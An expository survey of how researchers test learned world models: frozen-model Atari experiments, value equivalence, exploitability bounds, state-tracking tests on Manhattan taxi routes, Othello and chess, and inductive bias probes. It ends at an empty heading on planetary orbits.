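The new policies from DreamerV3 and STORM did no better than random play. The other three won some points, so their models had captured part of the game, though DIAMOND's results varied widely from game to game. Each agent had only one training run, so the comparison between agents is unreliable, but every score fell by at least 15 points.

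The researchers repeated the comparison on all 26 games of the Atari100K benchmark, leaving out DIAMOND because it would have needed about 17 days of computing per game. The new policy scored lower than the original agent in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. But the losses varied greatly. In Boxing, DreamerV3's score fell from 82.7 to −0.7, while Simulus's fell only from 97.0 to 67.1. Simulus lost less than 3% in Freeway, and its new policy beat the original agent in Krull. STORM's new policies scored zero in 13 games, including Krull, where random play earns about 1,600 points. This suggests a general fault in how STORM's frozen model responds to actions, not just gaps in what it learned about particular games.

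### How a weak model can train a strong agent

During joint training, the model only has to be right about the situations that the current policy reaches. If a policy that has kept its paddle near the bottom of the screen starts to move up, the model's first predictions may be poor, but the next round of real play supplies records of these moves. If a wrong prediction has taught the policy a bad habit, the habit fails in the real game and the failure becomes training data. A frozen model receives no such corrections, and a new policy may reach situations that the model predicts badly.

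Lu and colleagues suggest that the model in such an agent may act mainly as a "local data augmentor", which produces variations on recent experience. They tested this by freezing the models at different points in training, while the agents continued to play the real game and improve their policies. All runs lasted 1.5 times as long as normal training:

| When the model was frozen | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
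|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| At 50% of normal training | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
| At 75% | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| At 100% | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

The researchers conclude that constant updating explains part of the gap. If it explained the whole gap, freezing the model would have hurt every agent, and earlier freezes would have hurt more. DreamerV3 did collapse, and DIAMOND and TWISTER got worse. But Simulus did better with a frozen model, and DIAMOND declined most when the freeze came latest.

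*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) supports the idea that models fail where they have little data. The researchers trained a video model on 427 hours of recordings from 210 tasks and developed signals that predict where it will go wrong. They adapted the model to an unfamiliar environment with as few as 50 real runs by collecting new data where these signals were high.

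### Teaching the models about the ball

A ball that covers four pixels makes up only 0.1% of a frame of 64 by 64 pixels, so a model can leave it out and still have a very small average error. Lu and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × average squared error over the ball's pixels

The weight λ determines how much the ball counts. An image segmentation program marked the ball in 100,000 recorded steps of play. The researchers trained each kind of model on these records three times with the new term and three times without it. They then trained policies on the frames the models generated, using the same learning procedure for every model.

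The extra term raised the average result in real Pong by between 5.8 and 12.0 points for four of the five models. The best policies, from DIAMOND's model, rose from −9.6 to −1.0, a narrow loss. The policies from STORM's model stayed at −21, probably because drawing the ball better does not fix a paddle that fails to respond to the agent's actions.

These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried three values of λ for each model and reported the best. The wrong value could do harm, as when DIAMOND's policies fell to −20.8 with λ = 1. Changing the training records could also make a larger difference than any gain from the extra term. Without that term, policies from Simulus's model averaged −16.8 when the records came from DIAMOND's play and 1.0 when they came from STORM's.

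### Judging a model by the decisions it supports

A developer who wants a good Pong player may reply that none of this matters. The purpose of Simulus's model was to train an agent, and the agent beats its opponent by more than 20 points. Yu and colleagues defend a general version of this view: a world model meant for decisions should be judged by the decisions it supports. They arrange the existing kinds of evidence on a ladder:

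| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| L0 | Does the output look realistic? |
| L1 | Does the prediction match what happened in held-out recordings? |
| L2 | Does it fit the instruction, the task and the objects in the scene? |
| L3 | Does it obey intuitive physics, e.g. do solid objects stay out of each other? |
| L4 | When the action changes, does the prediction change correctly? |
| L5 | Does the model correctly predict reward or success? |
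| L6 | Does it rank a given set of policies as the real environment would? |
| L7 | Does using the model lead to better decisions? |

The first four levels examine the prediction itself. L4 is usually the first to involve an intervention. The tester starts twice from the same situation, takes a different action each time and compares the outcomes with those the model predicts. L5 to L7 give the most direct evidence that the model is useful for decisions.

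A model can do well at a higher level and poorly at a lower one. For example, V-JEPA 2 predicts abstract features of future video instead of pixels, so it produces no realistic pictures, but robots can use it to plan. Yu and colleagues also warn against letting beautiful video make up for failures at L4 to L6. They ask developers to state the tasks, policies, time horizon and use they intend a model for, because no single score suits every use.

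The test with frozen models is itself an L7 test, since it scores each model by how well a policy trained in it plays the real game. The Pong results therefore show that a model can be very useful for training an agent that keeps collecting fresh data, but nearly useless as a replacement for the game. They do not show a conflict between accuracy and usefulness.

### Value equivalence

Even a model that replaces the environment need not copy everything in it. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward that an agent can expect from there on. A planner can calculate values by starting with a guess v and repeatedly applying an update:

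new v(state) = average of [reward + γ × v(next state)]

The average is over the policy's actions and the model's predicted next states, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

Suppose that a left turn takes a taxi one minute and leads to Elm Street with probability 0.7 and to Oak Street with probability 0.3. A model wrongly puts these probabilities at 0.2 and 0.8. If the station is five minutes from both streets, both sets of probabilities predict a trip of 6 minutes, so the model is equivalent to the city for trips to the station. But if the hospital is five minutes from Elm Street and nine from Oak Street, the expected time to get there is 7.2 minutes, and the model wrongly predicts 9.2.

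Grimm and colleagues argue that a model with limited capacity should use it to represent what affects value. They prove that training for accurate prediction can select a model that is not value equivalent, even when the permitted class contains a value-equivalent model. A small model trained to predict everything may therefore get the parts that affect value wrong.

They also prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, until only the true model remains. On a 10 by 10 grid with four actions, the transition probabilities have 39,600 degrees of freedom. Requiring the model to give correct updates for four suitable policies and 50 independent functions leaves at most 20,000 of these, and with 100 functions none are left. This agrees with the theorem of Richens and colleagues that success at a sufficiently wide range of goals requires accurate transition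 probabilities.

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi. Its model learns to predict rewards, values and the policy's choices, but not the next observation. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 20 or 30 MuZero agents on each of three tasks, including the Atari game Breakout. They compared the models' predicted rewards for sequences of actions with the actual rewards. The errors grew as the tested policy differed more from the one that had collected the data. MuZero still performs well despite these errors because its search favours actions that its policy already prefers, and the model is more accurate for those.

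By its own standard, MuZero's model is roughly right only for a narrow set of policies. The follow-up paper *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) introduced a version of the value equivalence principle that drops the set of functions and requires a model only to give the correct value of each policy. Under this version, as He and colleagues explain, guaranteeing optimal planning requires the correct value for every deterministic policy.

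### Irrelevant detail or missing dynamics?

A value-equivalent model of Pong could get the background colour wrong, but it would have to include the ball. Every point depends on whether the paddle hits the ball, so a model in which the ball disappears will predict the wrong values for the moves that follow.

In DreamerV3, TWISTER and STORM, the latent state might still encode the ball's position when the decoder leaves the ball out of the picture. But decoder errors cannot explain why the new policies for these agents lost badly in the real game, because those policies learned directly from latent states and never used the pictures.

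The learning procedure may explain some of the losses. Policies from the same frozen DIAMOND model averaged −9.6 with DIAMOND's own procedure and −19.7 with the common procedure used in the ball experiments. Yu and colleagues call L7 evidence "entangled" for this reason. Still, the extra term for the ball changed only how the models were trained, and it improved four of the five. Together with the videos, this is good evidence that the models lacked dynamics that matter for winning. The models lacked these dynamics only in some situations, since the agents' own policies could play consistent games inside the models.

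### Testing dynamics without reward

A tester can avoid the entanglement by leaving out rewards and policies altogether. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SmallWorlds*, built ten simple physics tasks, such as a pendulum, a bouncing ball and a spinning top. They also converted existing environments, including Pong, to the same format, in which the model receives the full state as numbers. All models trained on the same randomly collected episodes. In the test, each model saw 10 steps and had to predict the next 90 from the actions alone. The table gives the average squared error for three of the tasks:

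| Type of model | Spinning top | Steady rotation | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model from DreamerV3 | 341.6 | 0.084 | 1,094.9 |
| Transformer | 64.1 | 0.023 | 545.7 |
| Diffusion Forcing | 2.3 | 0.0012 | 332.8 |
| MoSim | 0.63 | 0.00000013 | 2,683.9 |

The numbers can be compared only within a column. MoSim uses differential equations to model how positions and velocities change. It was by far the most accurate on both physics tasks and the least accurate on Pong, where the state can change abruptly. Li and colleagues also found that MoSim's errors grew exponentially over longer predictions. Other models' errors on the spinning top fell over time, probably because the top comes to rest and is then easy to predict.

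Such a test can reveal faults that do not show up in an agent's score, but not which of those faults matter. An error in the ball's position may make the agent lose a point when the ball is close to the paddle and have no effect when the point is already over, yet the average counts both equally. Defenders of value equivalence would be right to say that a model could lower its average error without becoming more useful.

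### What a planner does with small errors

Small errors matter more when a planner searches for the best policy, because the search tends to pick policies that the model overrates. For example, a robot might earn one point per step until it falls over, and nothing afterwards. It can walk forwards safely, or sideways with a 1% risk of falling at each step. Its model swaps the two risks, so no predicted probability is off by more than one percentage point.

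With γ = 0.99, walking without ever falling is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. A 1% risk of falling at each step reduces this to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. The planner therefore chooses to walk sideways, with a predicted return of 100 points and a real return of about 50. Yu and colleagues call this difference the *exploitability gap*. With γ = 0.9, the planner looks less far ahead and the values are 10 and 9.2, so the same error reduces the return by only about 8%.

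This example follows a construction in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the environment. The paper proves that this is almost unavoidable when the available policies include all small adjustments of at least one policy. The only exceptions are when the model ranks all the policies exactly as the environment does, or when the model or the environment gives every policy the same value. In all other cases, some small adjustment raises the predicted value and lowers the real one. This holds even among nearly optimal policies.

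The theorem says that a reversed pair exists, but the difference in value may be negligible and a planner may never find it. The paper therefore also limits how bad a reversal can be. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no action's predicted outcomes are off by more than a total probability of δ, the model and the environment cannot disagree about two policies by more than about

δ × (1/(1 − γ))²

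This is 100δ for γ = 0.9 and 10,000δ for γ = 0.99. So a developer can tolerate a less accurate model if the planner looks only a short way ahead. These results cover environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe, and the bound describes the worst case.

In the Dyna loop, fresh data tend to correct a model error once the policy starts to exploit it, but errors in a frozen model remain. A tester can check whether exploitation caused a bad result by comparing the policy's return inside the model with its return in the real game. A policy that wins inside the model but loses in the real game has exploited the model, while one that loses in both never learned to play.

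### Which claims a usefulness score supports

A high score in the real environment supports the claim that the whole system makes good decisions there. Yu and colleagues accept that this may be enough for a developer choosing between two Pong-playing agents. To attribute the success to the world model, the developer would also have to change or remove the model while keeping the rest of the system the same.

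Claims about reusing the model need further tests. If a company wants to sell its model as a simulator for training agents, it should report how well new policies trained in the frozen model perform in the real environment. If customers will use the model to choose between existing policies, the company should show that the model ranks them correctly, including policies unlike those that collected the training data. If customers will set new goals, the model must also predict what matters for those goals, since a taxi model used only for trips to the station may be useless for getting to the hospital.

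## Testing whether a model keeps track of the state

A model that gives taxi directions to new destinations needs to keep track of where the taxi is. A network trained only to predict the next turn doesn't output the taxi's position, so a tester has to infer from the predicted turns whether the network is tracking it. A single legal turn is weak evidence of this, as cumulative Connect-4 showed for moves in a game. Vafa and colleagues therefore test which longer continuations a network accepts.

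### Telling two states apart

A hypothetical district has nine junctions in three rows of three. All streets are one-way and run east or south, and every trip goes from the north-west corner to the south-east corner. A trip is therefore two moves east (E) and two moves south (S) in some order. The district is a finite automaton whose states are the nine junctions.

After one move, the taxi is at junction A, just east of the start, or at junction B, just south of it. Both junctions permit E and S, so the legal next moves don't distinguish them. But the taxi can go south twice from A and only once from B, so the continuation SS is legal only from A.

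The Myhill-Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two states of a finite automaton without duplicate states, some continuation is legal from one but not the other, though the shortest such continuation may be long. Two histories that lead to the same state have the same legal continuations. For example, ES and SE both lead to the central junction, and from there the taxi can finish the trip with either ES or SE, whichever way it came.

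Vafa and colleagues call the set of shortest distinguishing continuations the *Myhill-Nerode boundary*. A continuation belongs to the boundary between A and B if all its moves are legal from A and all but the last are legal from B. In the small district, the boundary consists of SS, SES and ESS.

### Compression and distinction

The *sequence compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary between them is empty, so the model makes an error if it accepts any continuation after one history and rejects it after the other. (This kind of compression has nothing to do with description length.) The *sequence distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states and compares the model's boundary with the true one:

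recall = share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second

precision = share of the model's boundary that is really legal after the first history and illegal after the second

Suppose a network has learned the shortcut "never make the same move three times in a row", and otherwise permits both moves until the taxi has made four moves. It permits exactly the right options for each of the first three moves of every trip. Its errors come at the fourth move. After ESE, for example, it permits another E, although the taxi is already at the eastern edge.

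This network fails the compression test at the central junction. After ES it accepts EE, because ESEE never repeats a move three times in a row, but after SE it rejects EE, because SEEE does. Its compression precision for this pair of histories is 0. The distinction test for junctions A and B gives a better result:

| Continuation | True status from A | True status from B | Network after E | Network after S |
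|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS | legal | illegal | accepts | rejects |
| SES | legal | illegal | accepts | accepts |
| ESS | legal | illegal | accepts | accepts |

The network recognises one of the three distinguishing continuations, so its recall is 1/3. The only continuation in its own boundary, SS, is correct, so its precision is 1.

A tester needs both tests. A predictor that allowed every move after every history would treat any two histories alike, so it would get a perfect score on the compression test but a distinction recall of 0.

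A real city has far too many continuations to check them all. For the compression test, Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations from the model after one history and check whether the model also accepts them after the other. For distinction recall, they check true continuations of up to five moves. Trained networks give every move some probability, so the researchers count a move as accepted only if its probability is above a threshold of ε = 0.01.

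### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets between them. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns in eight compass directions. The state was the current intersection together with the destination. The researchers made three sets of routes:

- 2.9 million shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides;
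- 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, for which they lengthened streets at random to imitate traffic;
- 91 million random walks, which chose a street at random at every intersection.

They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next turn. The one for shortest routes had 89 million parameters and the other two had 1.5 billion each. All three were good at ordinary navigation between pairs of places that they had not seen together in training. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Their top prediction for the next turn was legal almost 100% of the time. The new tests gave very different results:

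| Training routes | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly but treated histories that led to the same state differently about half the time. The other two did badly on both tests. Part of the reason may be that shortest routes omit many legal turns, so training on them does little to raise the probability of wasteful turns. A network could then reject a legal but wasteful continuation even if it had kept track of the taxi.

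The researchers also drew the map that each network's routes implied. They placed the real intersections on a blank map and followed 6,400 generated routes, adding the real street wherever a turn was legal. When a turn was illegal, they added a false street, chosen to make as many of the following turns as possible make sense. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they took a set of correct routes and randomly changed turns in as many routes as the network had got wrong. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

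This control rules out scattered errors, but a driver with a perfect map who lost track of their position would also make a series of turns that made no sense from where the car actually was. The origins and destinations were also farther apart than was typical in the network's training data. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same random-walk network and found a typical distance of 32 moves in such tests, compared with 9 in training. The training distances were short because even long random walks often end near their start.

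### What a detour does

To find out whether the low scores matter in practice, Vafa and colleagues introduced detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn and let it continue from there. A random detour was any legal turn, and an adversarial one was the legal turn that the network considered least likely. They made sure that a valid route to the destination always remained. The table gives the share of trips with a valid route, with random detours before the slash and adversarial ones after it:

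| Training routes | No detours | 1% per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.51 |

The shortest routes in the training data had about 38 turns on average. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about 68% of trips that long would have no detour (0.99³⁸ = 0.68). The network completed 66% of trips in the test with adversarial detours, so it seems to have failed on nearly every trip that included one. The tester made the wasteful turns and the network only had to find a way on from there, so a reluctance to make wasteful turns cannot explain these failures.

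The random-walk network failed to compress half the states, yet it still completed 97% of its trips when random detours replaced half its turns. Poor compression did not make it fragile under these conditions. The network began to fail often only when detours replaced three quarters of its turns.

Later experiments also suggest that compression and robustness can come apart. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained networks on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. Besides ordinary next-turn training, they tried two methods that predict eight turns ahead (MTP and JTP) and their own method, NextLat, in which the network also learns to predict its own next internal state. These are the results, with random detours at 75% of turns:

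| Training method | Sequence compression | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn only | 0.65 | 85% |
| MTP | 0.64 | 95% |
| JTP | 0.32 | 87% |
| NextLat | 0.71 | 95% |

NextLat came first or joint first on both measures. JTP had only half the compression score of ordinary training but handled detours slightly better, while MTP improved the handling of detours by ten points without improving compression. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that MTP improved compression on the Manhattan benchmark, so its effect on compression may depend on the set-up. Four networks are too few to estimate a correlation, but they show that a tester cannot infer robustness from a compression score alone.

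### Othello

The test results agree more closely for Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 by 8 board. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing networks, one trained on championship games and the other on computer-generated games. Both did well on older tests, which check whether the predicted next move is legal and whether a tester can read the board from the network's internal activity. But the championship network scored 0.00 for compression, 0.65 for distinction precision and 0.27 for distinction recall, while the other network scored 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00.

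Both networks produced valid games when they chose every move. When random legal moves replaced 10% of their choices, the championship network completed only 5% of its games without an illegal move, while the other completed 97%. The championship network had learned from strong players, who avoid most legal moves. In Othello, as in Manhattan, the network trained on less sensible behaviour tracked the state better, presumably because that behaviour covered more of the environment.

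### Seating puzzles for language models

Vafa and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on puzzles in which three people sit in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that fit everything the model has been told. For example, "A is in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" leave the same two arrangements, because both put A in the middle. Any further statement that is possible after one is therefore possible after the other. The researchers asked the models directly whether a statement was possible, so this test did not need a probability threshold.

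| Language model | Puzzles solved | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 77% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed everyone's seat, but it usually failed the compression test, which involves partial information. That test is strict, because the researchers tried five further statements for each pair of histories and counted a single disagreement as a failure. If a model answers each question correctly with probability 0.84 and makes its errors independently, its answers after the two histories agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73, and all five pairs of answers agree with probability 0.73⁵, or about 0.21. GPT-4 could therefore have received its score while usually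 being right about which statements are possible, though that would still be much worse than its perfect record on the complete puzzles.

These language models date from 2024 or earlier, and other models of the period also had difficulty tracking state. In one task in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), the open model Mixtral correctly answered 80% of questions about an initial arrangement, but only 40% after ten swaps.

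*From Word to World* (2025) had language models predict the next state of simulated environments described in text. In SciWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 57% of next states correctly without examples and 73% with three. In WebShop, a more open-ended environment, accuracy levelled off in the mid-50s even with examples. These figures measure predictions of a single step, so they don't show whether a model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state.

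*Beyond Memorization* (2026) instead asked models to construct finite automata from descriptions. On familiar types of problem, GPT-5.1 succeeded 84% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 85% and Grok 4.1 about 90%. The paper warns that the models may have retrieved similar examples from their training data. A model that can write down an automaton may still lose track of the state when it has to follow the automaton through a long history. The models in both studies are from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

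### The threshold and the length of the ride

The Manhattan scores depend heavily on the threshold ε. Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests with other values, using fewer samples. These are the results for the random-walk network:

| ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
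| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a very low threshold, the network accepts nearly everything, so it compresses well but no longer distinguishes states. Vafa and colleagues point out that no threshold gives perfect scores on all three measures, and conclude that the network's world model is incoherent at every setting. But at ε = 0.0001 all three scores are fairly high, so the claim that the network fails to compress half the states depends partly on the choice of 0.01. The ranking depends less on the threshold, since the network trained on shortest routes still scores only 0.36, 0.29 and 0.29 at ε = 0.0001.

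The compression test also becomes stricter as continuations get longer. If each of the 30 continuations has 30 turns, the network has to pass 900 checks for each pair of histories. A network that independently failed each check with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would pass all 900 about 41% of the time. Vafa and colleagues found that the random-walk network scored 100% on compression when they looked only one turn ahead, and 50% with full continuations. On their account, this shows why next-turn tests miss errors about the state. But longer continuations also give a network more opportunities to lose track of the state after the two histories have ended.

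Beckmann and colleagues tested this second explanation. They inspected 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which failed the compression test. In every pair, they could read the correct shared intersection from the network's internal activity after both histories. They then kept the same histories but moved the destination farther away, which made the continuations longer. The compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the intersection was still readable after both histories in 99.8% of cases. Across seven ranges of distance, the score fell as illegal moves rose, with a correlation of −0.957.

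This is strong evidence that the compression score partly measures the difficulty of the remaining ride. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of a faulty map, but this doesn't show that the network is reliable. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the network has an accurate map but sometimes loses track of its position. When they strengthened the network's internal signal for the correct position, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with adversarial detours rose from 63% to 72%. The remaining failures suggest that losing track of its position may not be the network's only problem.

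Both tests also require a known automaton, because the tester has to know when two histories lead to the same state. This is easy for board games and street maps but hard for a conversation or a laboratory. Vafa and colleagues regard this requirement as the main limitation of their work. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) avoids it by checking only whether a model's responses are consistent with each other, but a consistently wrong model could pass such a test.

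### Looking for the move that breaks a chess model

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) avoid the threshold by looking only at the move a model chooses. They call a model *sound* if it chooses a legal move after every legal history that leaves one available. A single counterexample refutes soundness, so they use an adversary to search for one.

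The test used 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each, trained to predict moves in chess games. There was one model for each combination of six sets of games, three of them random, and four training methods. Each model played Black against different adversaries, which made only legal moves. An adversary wins if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over. For each legal move it could make, the strongest adversary checks how much probability the model would give to its most likely illegal reply, then plays the move that makes this probability highest. Each model played 1,000 games against each adversary, starting from ten-move openings taken from the model's training data.

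The table compares four models with ordinary next-token training. The last three columns show how often each opponent made the model break the rules:

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary test games | Random legal moves | Model's least expected move | Strongest adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95% | 95% | 99.6% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 85% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67% | 52% | 97% |
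| 16 million human | 99.9% | 11% | about 7% | about 39% |

The model trained on 10 million random games scores almost perfectly in the first column of results, but the strongest adversary got it to break the rules in 97% of games. In about half of those games, it broke them by wrongly predicting that the game had ended, which is a different kind of error from moving a piece that isn't there. The model still broke the rules in 26% of games when it played both sides after the opening, with no adversary.

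The adversarial detours in Manhattan use the same method as playing the move to which a chess model assigns the lowest probability. In chess, this method was no more effective against these models than random moves, probably because a model assigns most random moves a low probability anyway. The detour test may therefore have overstated how robust the random-walk taxi network is. A stronger adversary would choose the detours most likely to produce an illegal turn.

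The model trained on human games from the website Lichess was much harder to beat, which seems to contradict the finding that random data give better world models. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that this model was good at keeping games in familiar positions. When they replaced the openings with random legal moves, the strongest adversary's success rate rose from about 39% to 67% after 20 such moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. Even an opponent that played at random beat the model in 50% of games after 60 random opening moves.

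Training on the rules more directly did not solve the problem. In one method, the model learned to spread its probability evenly over all legal moves instead of predicting the move the player made. With the Lichess games, this model chose legal moves 99.98% of the time in test games, but random play still made it fail in 91% of games. Many models trained this way broke down suddenly once a game exceeded 150 moves, the limit in the training data. A model that relied only on the board position should not fail at that point. Part of the cause may be how these networks encode a move's place in the sequence, because some networks with a different encoding could make legal moves beyond the limit.

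The adversary's success rate therefore depends on the opening, the length of the game and the adversary's skill, and doesn't measure how much of chess a model has learned. The strongest adversary also needs to see the probabilities the model gives to illegal moves. Vafa and colleagues could not see the probabilities of the language models they tested on seating puzzles, so they had to ask the models questions instead.

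## Testing what a model carries over to new problems

Sequence compression and distinction test a network at the job it was trained for. Developers often train a large network once and then adapt it to smaller jobs with little data, a process called *fine-tuning*. Suppose the taxi company asks its drivers to start estimating fares. A driver who knows the map can learn this from a few examples, because the fare depends on where the trip starts and ends, while one who has memorised routes has to learn the fares route by route.

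In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues base a test on this difference, called the *inductive bias probe*. It examines which situations a network treats as alike when it learns something new. Despite its name, it does not read the network's internal activity.

### The inductive bias probe

The tester chooses the world model to test for, which assigns every sequence x to a state φ(x). The tester then tosses a coin for each state and uses the result to label every sequence that leads to that state. Sequences that lead to the same state therefore have the same label, and the labels have no other pattern. The tester fine-tunes the network on 100 labelled sequences (the dataset D) and records its answers m(x; D) for other sequences. Vafa and colleagues repeat this with 100 datasets, starting each time from the original network.

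The first measure, R-IB, is the inductive bias towards *respecting* state. It is the share of same-state pairs that get the same answer:

R-IB = P( m(x; D) = m(x′; D) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

The second, D-IB, is the inductive bias towards *distinguishing* state. It is the share of different-state pairs that get different answers:

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x; D) = m(x′; D) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

Both are averages over all the datasets. For example, take a row of five positions. An agent starts at position 1 and can move right (R), move left (L) or stay, but cannot leave the row. RR and RRRL both lead to position 3. After fine-tuning, the tester asks about six new sequences, two for each of three positions:

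| Position reached | Answer to first sequence | Answer to second sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three same-state pairs agree, so R-IB is 2/3. Four of the 12 different-state pairs agree, so D-IB is 1 − 4/12, or 2/3.

Even a perfect learner gives two different states the same answer about half the time, because the coin tosses often match. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is an uninformative model's score. A network that always gives the same answer gets 1 for R-IB and 0 for D-IB. A network that answers at random gets 0 for R-IB but 1 for D-IB, because its answers for different states match as often as a perfect learner's do. A high D-IB therefore means little unless R-IB is also high.

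### Rows of positions and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on legal walks along rows of two to five positions and on 20 million Othello games. The next move the networks predicted as most probable was always legal for the five-position row and legal at least 99% of the time for Othello.

The networks did well on the probe when the row was short, but their scores fell as the row got longer. With five positions, an LSTM (an older type of network that keeps a running memory) scored 0.78 for R-IB and 0.92 for D-IB. The transformer scored lowest on both, at 0.48 and 0.68.

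For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned networks with random starting weights. They then tried all the networks on ordinary new tasks, such as saying after each move whether black or white has more discs. In this table of Othello results, the number before each arrow is for the untrained network and the number after it is for the one trained on games:

| Network | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on "who has more discs?" |
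|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (simple recurrent network) | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 76% → 79% |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 79% → 90% |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75% → 96% |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 82% → 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82% → 97% |

None of the trained networks comes close to 1 on either measure. Training the transformer on games left its R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, yet its accuracy on the new task rose by 20 percentage points. The transformer had evidently learned something from the games that helped it answer questions about the board, but the probe did not detect it.

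Vafa and colleagues combine the two measures into one score, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), and compare it with accuracy on three tasks of this kind. They report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 and conclude that networks with better scores transfer better to new tasks. However, they omit the signs of the correlations. Recalculating them from the published results for all ten networks gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so a higher combined score went with worse transfer.

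The untrained RNN explains a large part of the negative correlations, though they remain negative without it. Its answers were close to random, which gave it a D-IB of 0.99 and a combined score of about 23, while no other network scored above 5. It was also among the worst at the new tasks. R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy on the three tasks, at about 0.53, 0.59 and 0.77. This is some evidence that treating equal states alike helps a network learn new tasks, but ten networks are a small sample.

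The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. With 10 labelled examples instead of 100, the transformer's R-IB on Othello was 0.86 and its D-IB was 0.36. With 500, they were 0.58 and 0.85. The probe is therefore better for comparing networks under the same conditions than for deciding whether a particular network has a world model.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks, instead of relying fully on the state, group together states with the same legal next moves. In the row of five, the agent can't move left from position 1 or right from position 5, but all three moves are legal from positions 2, 3 and 4. Telling these three positions apart gives a network little immediate help in predicting legal moves.

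The researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole Othello board after each move. It often got the board wrong, but its wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. They then calculated D-IB separately for pairs with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. For the transformer, it was 0.46 when two different boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when their legal moves differed. D-IB was higher for pairs with different legal moves in all five networks, both in Othello and in the row of positions.

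The networks don't merge such boards completely, since a D-IB of 0.46 is well above 0. But the result helps explain how they can play legally yet learn new tasks about the board less efficiently than they might. As in cumulative Connect-4, grouping boards by their legal moves works for one move at a time but fails over longer sequences.

### Planetary orbits

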